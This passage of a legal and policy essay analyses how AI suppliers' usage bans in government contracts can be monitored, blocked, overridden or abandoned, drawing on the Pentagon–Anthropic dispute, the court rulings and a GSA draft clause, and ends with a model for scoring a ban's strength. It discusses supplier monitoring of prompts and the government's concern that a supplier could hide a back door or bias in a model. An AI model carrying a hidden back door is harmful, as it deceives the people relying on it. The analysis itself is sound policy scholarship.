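Monitoring has a drawback even when it blocks nothing, because a supplier that reads every prompt learns the customer's secrets, which in this case include military plans. Microsoft's rule against opening customers' files made its investigation harder, but the rule also protects hospitals and newspapers that use its cloud.

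Supporters of monitoring reply that a supplier can't remedy a breach it doesn't know about. Anthropic's bans applied to the Pentagon's work for about two years, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke them. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence of compliance, because Anthropic had no direct way to detect a breach.

Smith rejected the idea that Microsoft was behaving like a government. "We are a company", he wrote, and a company decides which products and services to offer. As in Anthropic's case, the argument is stronger when the customer can go elsewhere, and the ministry apparently could.

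The objection is much stronger against blocking than against monitoring. A contract could allow monitoring without blocking by having an independent auditor with a security clearance review the logs and tell the supplier only whether the customer had broken a ban. Claude Gov's monitor already recorded risk scores, so a clause giving an auditor access to those scores and the prompts that produced the highest ones could have made Anthropic's bans much easier to enforce. The clause would not have let the company interrupt an operation or read the Pentagon's plans.

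Automatic blocking could be limited to uses that both sides agree are forbidden and that a classifier can identify reliably. Mapping people from purchased records would be poorly suited to blocking until the parties agreed whether it counted as surveillance. The auditor would need the same agreement before calling the mapping a breach, and might not review the logs until the agency had finished its map.

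## How a restriction can be overridden, rewritten or abandoned under pressure

A supplier that negotiates a strong ban can still lose it later. Another document in the same contract may override the ban, the supplier may rewrite the policy that contains it, or the customer may pressure the supplier into dropping it. The wording can stay on the supplier's website, so an outsider may not notice that the ban no longer restrains a particular customer.

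### Order of precedence and the draft federal clause

A government contract for software usually combines several documents, such as the agency's order, the standard federal clauses, the integrator's terms and the supplier's usage policy. An order-of-precedence term sets which document prevails in a conflict. If the usage policy forbids tracking people without their consent but a higher-ranking document permits every lawful use, an agency that lawfully buys location records may use the model to map people's movements without their consent. Without a ranking, courts often let a specific term prevail over a general one, which would favour the ban.

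The two documents conflict only over the lawful uses that fit the ban's description (R ∩ L in the earlier notation). The ranking therefore turns a per se ban into one that covers only unlawful tracking, without changing its wording.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has drafted a clause for AI contracts across civilian agencies that would expressly override any conflicting policy or commercial agreement of the contractor or the company behind the model. The clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), numbered 552.239-7001, would go into every GSA contract for AI capabilities. It would count as part of the schedule of supplies and services, which comes first in GSA's usual order of precedence, above software licences. The text is a draft dated February 2026, so only an agency's signed contract can show whether the clause applies to that agency.

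Under the draft, the contractor grants the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract. The supplier could not withdraw the licence even if an agency broke the supplier's usage policy. The system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but the government may not use this rule to demand retraining or changes to the model's weights.

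That exception makes the rule on refusals hard to apply. A supplier would have to switch off a separate filter that blocked lawful requests for policy reasons, but it could argue that it may keep a refusal trained into the model, because removing that would require retraining. The agency could answer that a model which still refuses breaks the rule, and that the supplier should deliver a different version. The draft also leaves "discretionary" undefined, so a supplier might say that its model refuses to rank asylum claims because it ranks them unreliably, which is a technical limit rather than a policy.

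The draft would also make forbidden uses harder to detect. It requires "eyes off" handling, so the supplier's staff may read government prompts and outputs only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to incidents. The government can see a log of each such access. A supplier would have only a weak argument that a breach of its usage policy is an incident. The federal definition of "incident" includes violations of "acceptable use policies", but it is about information security, and the draft overrides the supplier's policy anyway.

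GSA would make the contractor responsible for the supplier's compliance, even if the supplier never signed the government contract. An integrator could not safely promise an agency every lawful use while its agreement with the supplier banned surveillance. It would have to choose another model or persuade the supplier to drop the ban, so the clause would put pressure even on suppliers that never dealt with the government directly.

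The draft lets the agency and the contractor jointly revise several paragraphs for a particular order, including the one that contains the licence and the rule on refusals, but not the paragraph on precedence. If an agency agreed to a ban on mass surveillance, the parties would therefore have to write it into the licence paragraph itself, because the clause would still override a reference to the supplier's policy.

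Such a clause makes sense for an agency that buys from a dozen suppliers. Without it, the agency would need to learn a dozen usage policies, and its staff might discover a refusal only in the middle of urgent work, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did. But the draft would also remove bans that an agency might have been happy to accept. It requires contractors to give the government the means to oversee the system but does not require the agency to use them. An agency that used the model to rank job applicants would need a qualified person to review the recommendations under Anthropic's general policy, but under the draft it would need one only if the law required it.

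### Israel's Project Nimbus contract

The Israeli government reportedly obtained an even stronger position in Project Nimbus, a cloud contract worth about $1.2 billion that it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The terms are not public, but in October 2025 The Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, described them from leaked finance ministry documents. According to that account, the companies may not suspend or restrict the government's access to their services, even if its use breaks their terms of service, and would face financial penalties for doing so.

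Google has said that the Israeli ministries using Nimbus agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy. That statement and the leaked terms could both be accurate, because the ministries may have promised to follow the policy while Google promised not to cut them off for breaking it. Google might still be able to complain or claim damages, but it would have given up the right to stop a prohibited use by suspending service.

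Microsoft could use that remedy against Unit 8200 because it had sold its services to the Israeli defence ministry on standard terms. The unit reportedly planned to move its data to Amazon's cloud. If Nimbus covered that storage, Amazon could not have responded as Microsoft did without breaking its contract. The Guardian also reported that Microsoft had hurt its own bid for Nimbus by refusing some of Israel's demands.

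### When a supplier rewrites its policy

Suppliers also change their own bans. In January 2024 OpenAI removed the words "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses. It kept a rule against using its services to harm people or develop weapons, and said that some national security work, such as cybersecurity, fitted its mission. An army that used OpenAI's models to plan fuel deliveries would have broken the old policy but not the new one.

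In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revision that mostly tightened its usage policy. It spelled out bans on attacks against computer networks and explicitly added high-yield explosives to the weapons that users may not develop. It also relaxed a broad ban on political campaign and lobbying content, so a customer could lose some permissions and gain others on the same day.

Whether a new version binds an existing customer depends first on the contract. Standard terms commonly let the supplier post a new version, give notice, and treat continued use as acceptance. A customer who dislikes the change can leave, but that is a poor option for a company whose product is built on the model.

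Changing the terms on a website without notifying existing customers may not bind them to the new terms. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a telephone company had posted new terms on its website, including a requirement to arbitrate disputes. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years without learning of them. A federal appeals court held that he could not have accepted terms he did not know about, and that customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes. A customer that already analysed location data could make the same argument if its supplier banned that work without notice.

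A supplier's power to change the terms is also discretionary, so the duty of good faith may limit it. A supplier that rewrote its definition of surveillance to drive out a customer that had a competing product would be in a weaker legal position than one that rewrote it in response to a new kind of misuse. A large customer can avoid the question by attaching a dated copy of the policy to its contract, so that the permissions it paid for and the supplier's bans both stay as they were on that date.

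GSA's existing rules on commercial supplier agreements give federal customers extra protection by barring suppliers from making material changes on their own. Both sides must sign a modification if a revision would alter the government's rights or reduce the service. A supplier therefore needs the agency's consent to tighten a ban. The agency will rarely object to loosening one, because it gains permissions, and the people the old ban protected normally cannot enforce it because they are not parties to the contract.

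The draft clause would also give the government some power to change the terms. If the government asked, contractors would have to make commercial efforts to implement AI directives that the White House budget office issued during the contract. Such a directive could change how a model behaves without a new negotiation over the usage policy.

### The January 2026 memo and the pressure on Anthropic

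The Pentagon accepted Anthropic's bans for about two years and then demanded that the company give them up. Neither a ranking of documents nor a change to Anthropic's policy had removed them. The Pentagon based its demand on an AI strategy memorandum that Secretary Hegseth issued on 9 January 2026. In a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts.

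The order changed the negotiations because an official who accepted Anthropic's exceptions would have to explain why they were compatible with the Secretary's instruction. But the quoted sentence requires a permission and does not expressly forbid limits alongside it. OpenAI's agreement contains such a permission and limits, although most of its published limits follow existing law. The memo gave the Pentagon a strong default, but officials still had some choice about what else to accept.

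At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He also threatened to use the supply chain label and the Defense Production Act, which rested on nearly opposite claims. The Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label treated its products as a danger to national security.

When the deadline passed, the government did much more than end a contract. President Trump's order to federal agencies warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful during a six-month phase-out. Hegseth announced that no business working with the military could have any commercial dealings with the company. As worded, this would have stopped a business that sold boots to the army from using Claude to answer customer emails. The government later conceded that no statute authorised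 Hegseth's order.

The pressure quickly reached Anthropic's other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted the company, worried about the government's actions, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stayed in force, could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That was much more than the value of its Pentagon agreement, which was worth at most $200 million over two years. A court suspended the measures on 26 March.

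### The government's reasons

Under Secretary Michael set out the case against Anthropic in a four-page memo on 2 March. He wrote that AI models are opaque and "acutely vulnerable to manipulation", and that a supplier could hide a bias or a back door in one. He argued that a manageable business dispute became a security threat as Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, sought a role in approving operations, used the talks for publicity, and questioned how the military was using Claude.

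After the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model, its case relied on whether Anthropic could be trusted. Its lawyers argued that a company with strong moral objections to some military uses might build those objections into its next model. They added that ordinary purchasing rules would not adequately cover Anthropic as a subcontractor, because its model could reach the Pentagon inside another company's product.

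Thayer accepts that officials cannot end judicial review merely by mentioning national security, but he objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses". A commander who plans an operation around a model has a problem if it won't work, whether the supplier intends sabotage or has sincere scruples.

The argument's weakness is that the Pentagon could simply stop buying Claude. Officials also kept dealing with Anthropic after calling it a threat. In April, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that the District Court cites.

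### The District Court's ruling for Anthropic

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Congress had assigned challenges under them to different courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California heard the challenge to the designation under the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The statute concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin read it as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component. Anthropic had stated its terms openly and argued for them for several months. The Pentagon's theory would have let the Secretary apply the label to any technology supplier he found too difficult to trust, which she thought would make the statute's limits meaningless.

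The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but the record contained only an assertion that none were available. Regulations called for a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic at the time, wrote it instead. He did so on the first business day after Hegseth had announced the result, which helped persuade Judge Lin that the stated reasons were a pretext.

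Her constitutional rulings matter more for other suppliers. A company that claims retaliation under the First Amendment must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government can still win if it proves it would have done the same anyway. Its lawyers said the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without saying anything about it.

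Judge Lin rejected that defence. The Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years, and nobody had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public. Michael's memo cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government's lawyers had also written that they feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. This suggested to her that Anthropic would have faced the measures even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms on the last day. She separately found that the government violated due process by damaging Anthropic's reputation and barring it from federal work without first giving it a chance to respond.

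The ruling protects a supplier that argues publicly for a restriction, but it does not entitle the supplier to a contract that contains one. Judge Lin's order does not stop the Pentagon from ending its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. A supplier that refuses a clause without speaking publicly would have a weaker First Amendment claim, because it would be harder to show that the government was punishing speech, but it could still rely on Judge Lin's reading of § 3252.

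### The appeals court's ruling for the Pentagon

The other designation was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (41 U.S.C. § 4713), and the challenge to it went directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. On 8 April three judges refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

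The same judges upheld the designation two to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas began the majority opinion by explaining that the Pentagon excluded Claude after Anthropic "refused to relax contractual prohibitions" on its use. So the court did not treat the contract dispute as background to some other danger.

The result depended on how the court read the verbs "manipulate" and "deny". The 2018 Act covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" its operation. Anthropic argued that the whole list describes hostile conduct, and that a court should read the general words in light of the specific ones around them. As CCIA explains, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling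 something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires a bad motive, so a supplier that controls what its product may do and declines to allow some uses can meet both.

Judge Karen Henderson read the same list differently in her dissent. She concluded from the surrounding words and the legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. An open contract term involves no deception, so it would fall outside her reading. She also pointed out that under the majority's definition, a supplier with an enforceable restriction creates a certainty of manipulation, which is odd because the statute is about risk.

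Her argument about context seems stronger on an ordinary reading, since a word that covers any firm with licence terms would be an odd one to list alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously". The majority's reply also has some force, because Congress attached "maliciously" to one item in the list and could have attached it to the others. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to different threats. CCIA is also critical, but it had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

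| | Designation under § 3252 | Designation under § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court and date | District court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does an open contract term count? | No, because the statute targets covert subversion | It can, because motive is irrelevant |
| Constitutional claims | Anthropic won on free speech and due process | Anthropic lost |
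| Result | The court set the designation aside | The designation stands |

The different statutes explain only part of the disagreement. The appeals court also held that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the Constitution, while Judge Lin had found two constitutional violations in much the same events. She also saw no emergency that could justify acting before Anthropic had a chance to respond, but the appeals court accepted the Pentagon's decision to exclude the company immediately on urgent national security grounds.

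### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Judge Lin's.

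The request was still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. The government's appeal against Judge Lin's preliminary order of March was on hold in another appeals court while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so both cases may yet reach the Supreme Court.

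### What a supplier risks by insisting on a term

If the appeals court's ruling stands, a supplier that refuses to drop a restriction risks losing the contract and being excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain. Exclusion could also reduce its sales to defence contractors, which would be barred from using its product in the Pentagon work that the designation covers. Under the ruling, a supplier can be excluded even if its motives are good and its service has been reliable.

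The majority's definitions could apply even more easily to a supplier with technical controls. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI says it can block the Pentagon's requests, and a filter that stops a lawful request literally "denies" the use of the product. That does not make a designation of OpenAI likely, because the statute permits the Pentagon to exclude a supplier but does not require it to. Officials can tolerate one company's filters and exclude another company over a contract term. A supplier that depends on their tolerance has a reason to avoid blocking requests in ways they would object to.

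This power has limits even after the September ruling. Hegseth's attempt to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic had no legal basis, and Judge Lin's order still stands against the measures she reviewed. A supplier with large private sales can survive exclusion from Pentagon work, as Anthropic has so far. But a small company that sells mainly to defence contractors might give up its restriction as soon as an official mentioned the label, without the matter ever reaching a court.

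Even a supplier that never gives in cannot restrict work that the customer moves to another supplier. Anthropic's ban covers only what the Pentagon does with Claude. If analysts move the location records to another company's model, only that company's terms apply. The Pentagon had agreements with OpenAI and Google within about two months of its break with Anthropic.

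## Comparing the strength of two restrictions

A ban's enforcement can be excellent or nonexistent, however broad its wording, so anyone comparing two bans has to rate several features separately before deciding which is stronger. Scholars of international relations had a similar problem with agreements between states, which range from treaties with their own courts to declarations that bind nobody.

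### The legalization scale

Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, rate international agreements on three features:

- **Obligation** is how firmly a rule binds. Unconditional duties are at the top, followed by duties with escape clauses, then wording that only urges. At the bottom are texts that expressly deny any legal force.
- **Precision** is how little room a rule leaves for reasonable disagreement. At the bottom, nobody can tell whether a state has complied.
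- **Delegation** is how much authority the parties give to outsiders. The scale for disputes runs from courts with binding powers, through arbitration and mediation, to plain political bargaining.

Obligation, precision and the authority given to outsiders can vary independently. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives outsiders almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 is moderately precise and expressly not binding. Abbott and colleagues sort agreements into eight types by rating each feature high or low. They rank the types by giving obligation the most weight and precision the least, and warn that the order is only approximate.

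The scale works well for some AI terms. Google's reported promise that its system "should not be used for" certain purposes is worded as a recommendation, so it rates low on obligation. The draft that would have applied "if the Pentagon deems it appropriate" resembles a common arms control treaty clause that lets a state withdraw if it "decides that extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. Abbott and colleagues call that clause self-judging because the withdrawing state decides whether the condition is met. Even so, negotiators first added it to put some limit on what might have looked like an unconditional right to leave.

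The article also illustrates how a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. If drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 below normal, a "drive slowly" sign will slow them down more than a speed limit of 55. But when no outsider interprets a rule, vague wording usually helps the party that wants to evade it.

The scale has four gaps when applied to AI contracts. By design, it leaves out how much a rule forbids. A contract that cited every surveillance statute, required the Pentagon to obey them and sent disputes to a court would rate high on all three features, yet it would forbid nothing beyond what the law already forbids. Delegation covers only authority given to outsiders, so the scale cannot distinguish a contract that lets the supplier decide from one that lets the customer decide. The scale counts monitoring and enforcement by international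 bodies, but not a supplier's ability to read or block a customer's requests. Finally, Abbott and colleagues note that political pressure can obscure how binding a rule is in practice, but they do not rate that pressure.

They also leave out compliance, because a scale that included it could not be used to test whether more legalized rules are better obeyed. For the same reason, it makes sense to rate an AI contract's terms before estimating their effect.

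### Eleven dimensions for AI restrictions

The list below keeps precision, divides obligation and delegation into narrower questions, and adds what a supplier can see, what it can block and how much pressure it faces. "Strong" means only that the forbidden use is less likely. A strong ban can still be a bad idea, such as when it stops a military base from defending itself.

| Dimension | Question | Weak | Middle | Strong |
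|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Does the ban cover lawful uses? | No | Some of them | All that fit the description |
| Reference | If the ban cites a rule, which version counts? | The current one, which the customer can rewrite | The current one, which only a legislature can change | A fixed one, or the ban cites no rule |
| Precision | How much can honest readers disagree? | On almost every case | On borderline cases | On very few cases |
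| First interpreter | Who decides while the use is under way? | The customer | A joint body | The supplier or an outsider |
| Final interpreter | Who settles a dispute? | The customer | A judge who defers to the customer | An independent judge or arbitrator |
| Standard of review | What must the supplier prove? | That the customer was dishonest | That its view was unreasonable | That the ban covers the use |
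| Forum and speed | When could a ruling come? | After the use is over | During a long project | Before the use, or within days |
| Visibility | How does the supplier learn of a breach? | From outsiders | From business records | From the requests themselves |
| Power to block | What can the supplier stop? | Nothing already delivered | The whole account | A single request |
| Precedence and change | Can something else displace the ban? | Yes, without the supplier's consent | Only if the supplier rewrites it | Only if both sides agree |
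| Exposure to pressure | What does it cost the supplier to insist? | Its business | One large contract | Very little |

A few of these scales depend on circumstances. For example, a fixed reference is stronger only if the rule later becomes looser. A ban that the supplier has the right to interpret is strong only if the supplier wants to enforce it.

Pressure can also strengthen a ban. Tillipman attributes OpenAI's amendment of 2 March to a public backlash that included an open letter from hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees and a user boycott that helped make Claude the App Store's most popular app. Competition usually weakens bans. Altman told his staff that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would in effect tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." By May, according to Fortune (2026), xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had joined OpenAI and Google in accepting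 similar terms that allow any lawful use, and only Anthropic had refused.

### Five restrictions compared

The next table applies these dimensions to three Pentagon agreements, Anthropic's general usage policy as an example of an ordinary commercial one, and open-weight licences that contain a use policy. It puts the final interpreter, the standard of review and the forum in one row, because the same clauses usually settle all three. Each cell begins with the kind of evidence behind it:

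- **Published** means that the text is public, or that a public document describes it. "Published claim" means that a company has described a term or safeguard without showing the contract language.
- **Reported** means that journalists have described it.
- **Court-found** means that it comes from the District Court's account of the undisputed facts, or follows directly from them.
- **Unknown** means that the public evidence does not settle the point.

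| | Anthropic's former Pentagon terms | OpenAI's Pentagon terms | Google's Pentagon terms | Ordinary commercial policy | Open-weight licence with a use policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | Court-found: covers lawful uses | Published: weapons ban depends on the law; surveillance ban disputed | Reported: covers lawful uses, but only "should not" | Published: many bans cover lawful uses | Published: differs by licence |
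| Reference | Court-found: none in the quoted words | Published: one dated directive, other rules undated | Reported: none in the quoted words | Published: none in the ban on tracking without consent | Published: differs by licence |
| Precision | Court-found: two short phrases; any definitions unknown | Published: key words undefined | Reported: "appropriate" undefined | Published: detailed, with some open words | Published: differs by licence |
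| First interpreter | Court-found: in practice, Pentagon staff | Published: nobody named, so whoever controls the system | Reported: the government | Published: the supplier, on suspicion | Published: in practice, the user |
| Final interpreter, standard and forum | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown: depends on the customer's contract | Unknown: a court may find no binding contract |
| Visibility | Court-found: neither prompts nor risk scores | Published claim: classifiers and cleared staff | Unknown | Court-found: real-time detection | Published: usually only what others reveal |
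| Power to block | Court-found: none after delivery | Published claim: "full discretion" over filters | Reported: must help adjust filters on request | Court-found: automatic intervention in some cases | Published: none over downloaded copies |
| Precedence and change | Unknown | Unknown | Reported: a no-veto term limits the ban | Published: the supplier can update it | Published: the policy is part of the licence |
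| Exposure to pressure | Court-found: severe | Reported: rivals offer looser terms | Reported: refusal carries legal and business risks | Unknown: depends on the customer | Unknown |

The kind of evidence matters most where a company's description goes further than its published text. An OpenAI spokesperson told Biddle that the signed agreement reflects all three of the company's red lines, including no use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". But the published weapons clause applies only where an existing rule requires human control. The table uses the clause because a court would start from it.

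OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies may not use its services without a new agreement. This restriction is harder to rate because OpenAI has not published a clause containing it. Carson told The Intercept (2026) that he did not believe some parts of the language. He pointed out that such an exclusion would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work in wartime. The exclusion may well exist, but it should count as a claim until the clause is public.

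Repetition can also make evidence look stronger than it is. 9to5Google and eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* both describe Google's terms, but they drew on the same report in The Information, so they count as one source. Axios had its own source, who confirmed that the deal allows "all lawful use". The permission in Google's agreement is therefore better established than the wording of its ban.

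An unknown cell is not evidence of a weak restriction. Biddle found no counterpart to OpenAI's blacked-out "System Oversight" section in the papers released about Google and xAI. This doesn't establish that Google has less oversight, because in September the government had not yet released the other companies' equivalents of OpenAI's classified deal, and Google's section could be in a document that nobody outside has seen.

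OpenAI's power to block has the same problem. The disputed phrase "minimal refusal rates" appeared under a heading about testing and refining the models. According to The Intercept, the version for classified networks has the same heading, but the government blacked out all the text below it. The public therefore cannot check what, if anything, replaced the phrase.

The open-weight column describes a minority of models. In Chae and colleagues' sample, 17.8 per cent had a customised licence with a built-in use policy, and another 3.4 per cent, all Google's Gemma models, had a separate policy. Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting websites could delist models that people repeatedly misuse, which would give the websites a limited power to block new downloads.

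A simple way to use the table is to check whether one ban is at least as strong as the other in every row. In the hiring example, Anthropic's general policy comes close to meeting this test, because both companies run the model themselves and Anthropic has the stricter rule on human review.

None of the Pentagon agreements is stronger than the others in every respect. Anthropic's former terms are stronger than OpenAI's on condition but, if OpenAI's account is right, weaker on visibility and blocking. Google's reported ban is clearer than OpenAI's about target selection but weaker on filters. OpenAI wrote that its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement", including Anthropic's. It may have more safeguards, but that does not establish that it would prevent more of the uses both companies wanted to rule out.

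### A simple model of prevention

To compare bans that are strong in different ways, it helps to choose one use and estimate the chance that each ban would prevent it. Suppose an agency wants to map the movements of two million Americans from purchased location records. The chance of prevention, P, is

P = c + (1 − c)·s·d·r

where

- c is the chance that the customer reads the ban as covering the use and obeys it;
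- s is the chance, if the customer goes ahead, that the final interpreter agrees with the supplier that the ban covers the use;
- d is the chance that the supplier detects the use;
- r is the chance that someone acts in time to stop it.

The customer can prevent the use on its own by obeying the restriction. If it disobeys, the other three events must all happen to prevent the use, so the model multiplies s, d and r. Condition, reference and precision affect both c and s. The choice of interpreter and the standard of review mostly affect s, while visibility affects d. The forum and the power to block affect r. An overriding document can reduce s or r, and pressure on the supplier mainly reduces r, because a frightened supplier may not act.

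The next table uses invented numbers to compare two bans. One covers lawful uses, but the supplier cannot monitor compliance. The other depends on the law, but the supplier monitors compliance closely.

| Ban | c | s | d | r | s·d·r | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per se, unmonitored | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.62 |
| Legality-conditioned, monitored | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.43 |
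| Per se, unmonitored, customer ignores it | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Legality-conditioned, monitored, customer ignores it | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.192 | 0.19 |

With a fairly cooperative customer, the per se ban has a 0.62 chance of preventing the use, compared with 0.43 for the monitored ban. Nearly all of that 0.62 comes from the customer's own obedience (c). If the customer ignores both bans, the monitored ban is about four times as likely to prevent the use. If c stays at 0.3 for the monitored ban, the per se ban is stronger only while its own c is above about 0.41.

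Much of the disagreement over Anthropic's and OpenAI's approaches is therefore about how far to trust the Pentagon. The more someone expects officials to look for a way around a clear promise, the more they should care about detection and blocking rather than wording. The same words can also lose force when a relationship breaks down. thezvi noted in March that outsiders did not know how much of Anthropic's protection came from its contract and how much from a good working relationship and the company's ability to leave. In the model, a good relationship raises c, so an identical ban signed after the quarrel would probably have prevented less.

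The model also gives a rough estimate of how much an improvement would help. If a security-cleared auditor raised d for the per se ban from 0.1 to 0.5, P would rise from 0.62 to 0.69 with the cooperative customer and from 0.045 to 0.225 with the customer that ignores the ban. The per se ban would then be stronger in both cases.

The comparison changes again in a long project where the customer ignores the ban and runs 20 searches, each of which the supplier may detect separately. A judge would probably rule the same way on all of them, so s counts only once. The chance that the supplier stops the project at some point is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 0.58, for the unmonitored per se ban. For the monitored ban it is about 0.30, because however many searches the supplier detects, the judge has only a 0.3 chance of agreeing that they are forbidden. With these numbers, the per se ban becomes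 the more likely of the two to stop the project at the eighth search, when the customer already has the results of the earlier ones.

### Where the model can mislead

The factors are not independent. A customer that expects the supplier to notice a breach is more likely to obey, so better monitoring raises c as well as d. A customer may also go ahead with a forbidden use because the case is unclear, which would make s lower for the uses that go ahead than for forbidden uses in general.

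Multiplying averages can also give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all forbidden uses are blatant, with s and d both at 0.9, and half are subtle, with both at 0.1. Each factor averages 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true average of s·d is 0.41, because the uses that a judge would condemn are also those that the supplier notices. If the customer hides its blatant uses well and leaves the subtle ones in the open, the true average falls to 0.09. It is better to estimate the factors for one specific use at a time.

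A contractual right can make r look higher than it is. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend so heavily on Claude that the administration would use "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. In that case, a right to terminate would do little to stop a use in time. Filters may face similar resistance. In a January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that may limit lawful military applications, and Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably be read to include technical safeguards.

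Secret terms are best treated as ranges of values. If nobody outside knows who finally interprets the monitored ban or by what standard, s might be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. With the other numbers unchanged, P would be between 0.43 and 0.70. The per se ban's 0.62 falls inside that range, so nobody can rank the two bans until the dispute clause is public.

Adding up the eleven dimensions into one score can hide a serious weakness, because high scores on some dimensions make up for low scores on others. Suppose each dimension is worth 0, 1 or 2 points. A ban that scores 0 on visibility and power to block and 2 on everything else would get 18 out of 22, and a ban that scores 1 on every dimension would get 11. Yet the 18-point ban would rely almost entirely on leaks against a customer that ignored it in secret.

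How much one dimension adds to a restriction's strength can also depend on the others. *The Concept of International Delegation* notes that precision is a sign of high legalization but can be a sign of low delegation. A precise rule leaves an outside interpreter less to decide. Similarly, the vague word "mass" weakens a surveillance ban only slightly if an independent arbitrator interprets it, but it can leave the ban with almost no force if the customer does. A scoring system that gives precision a fixed number of points would therefore misjudge at least one of these contracts.

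A short description of one use is more informative than a score. For the mapping project under Anthropic's former terms, the description could be a single sentence saying that the ban probably applied, but the company could neither see the work nor stop it.
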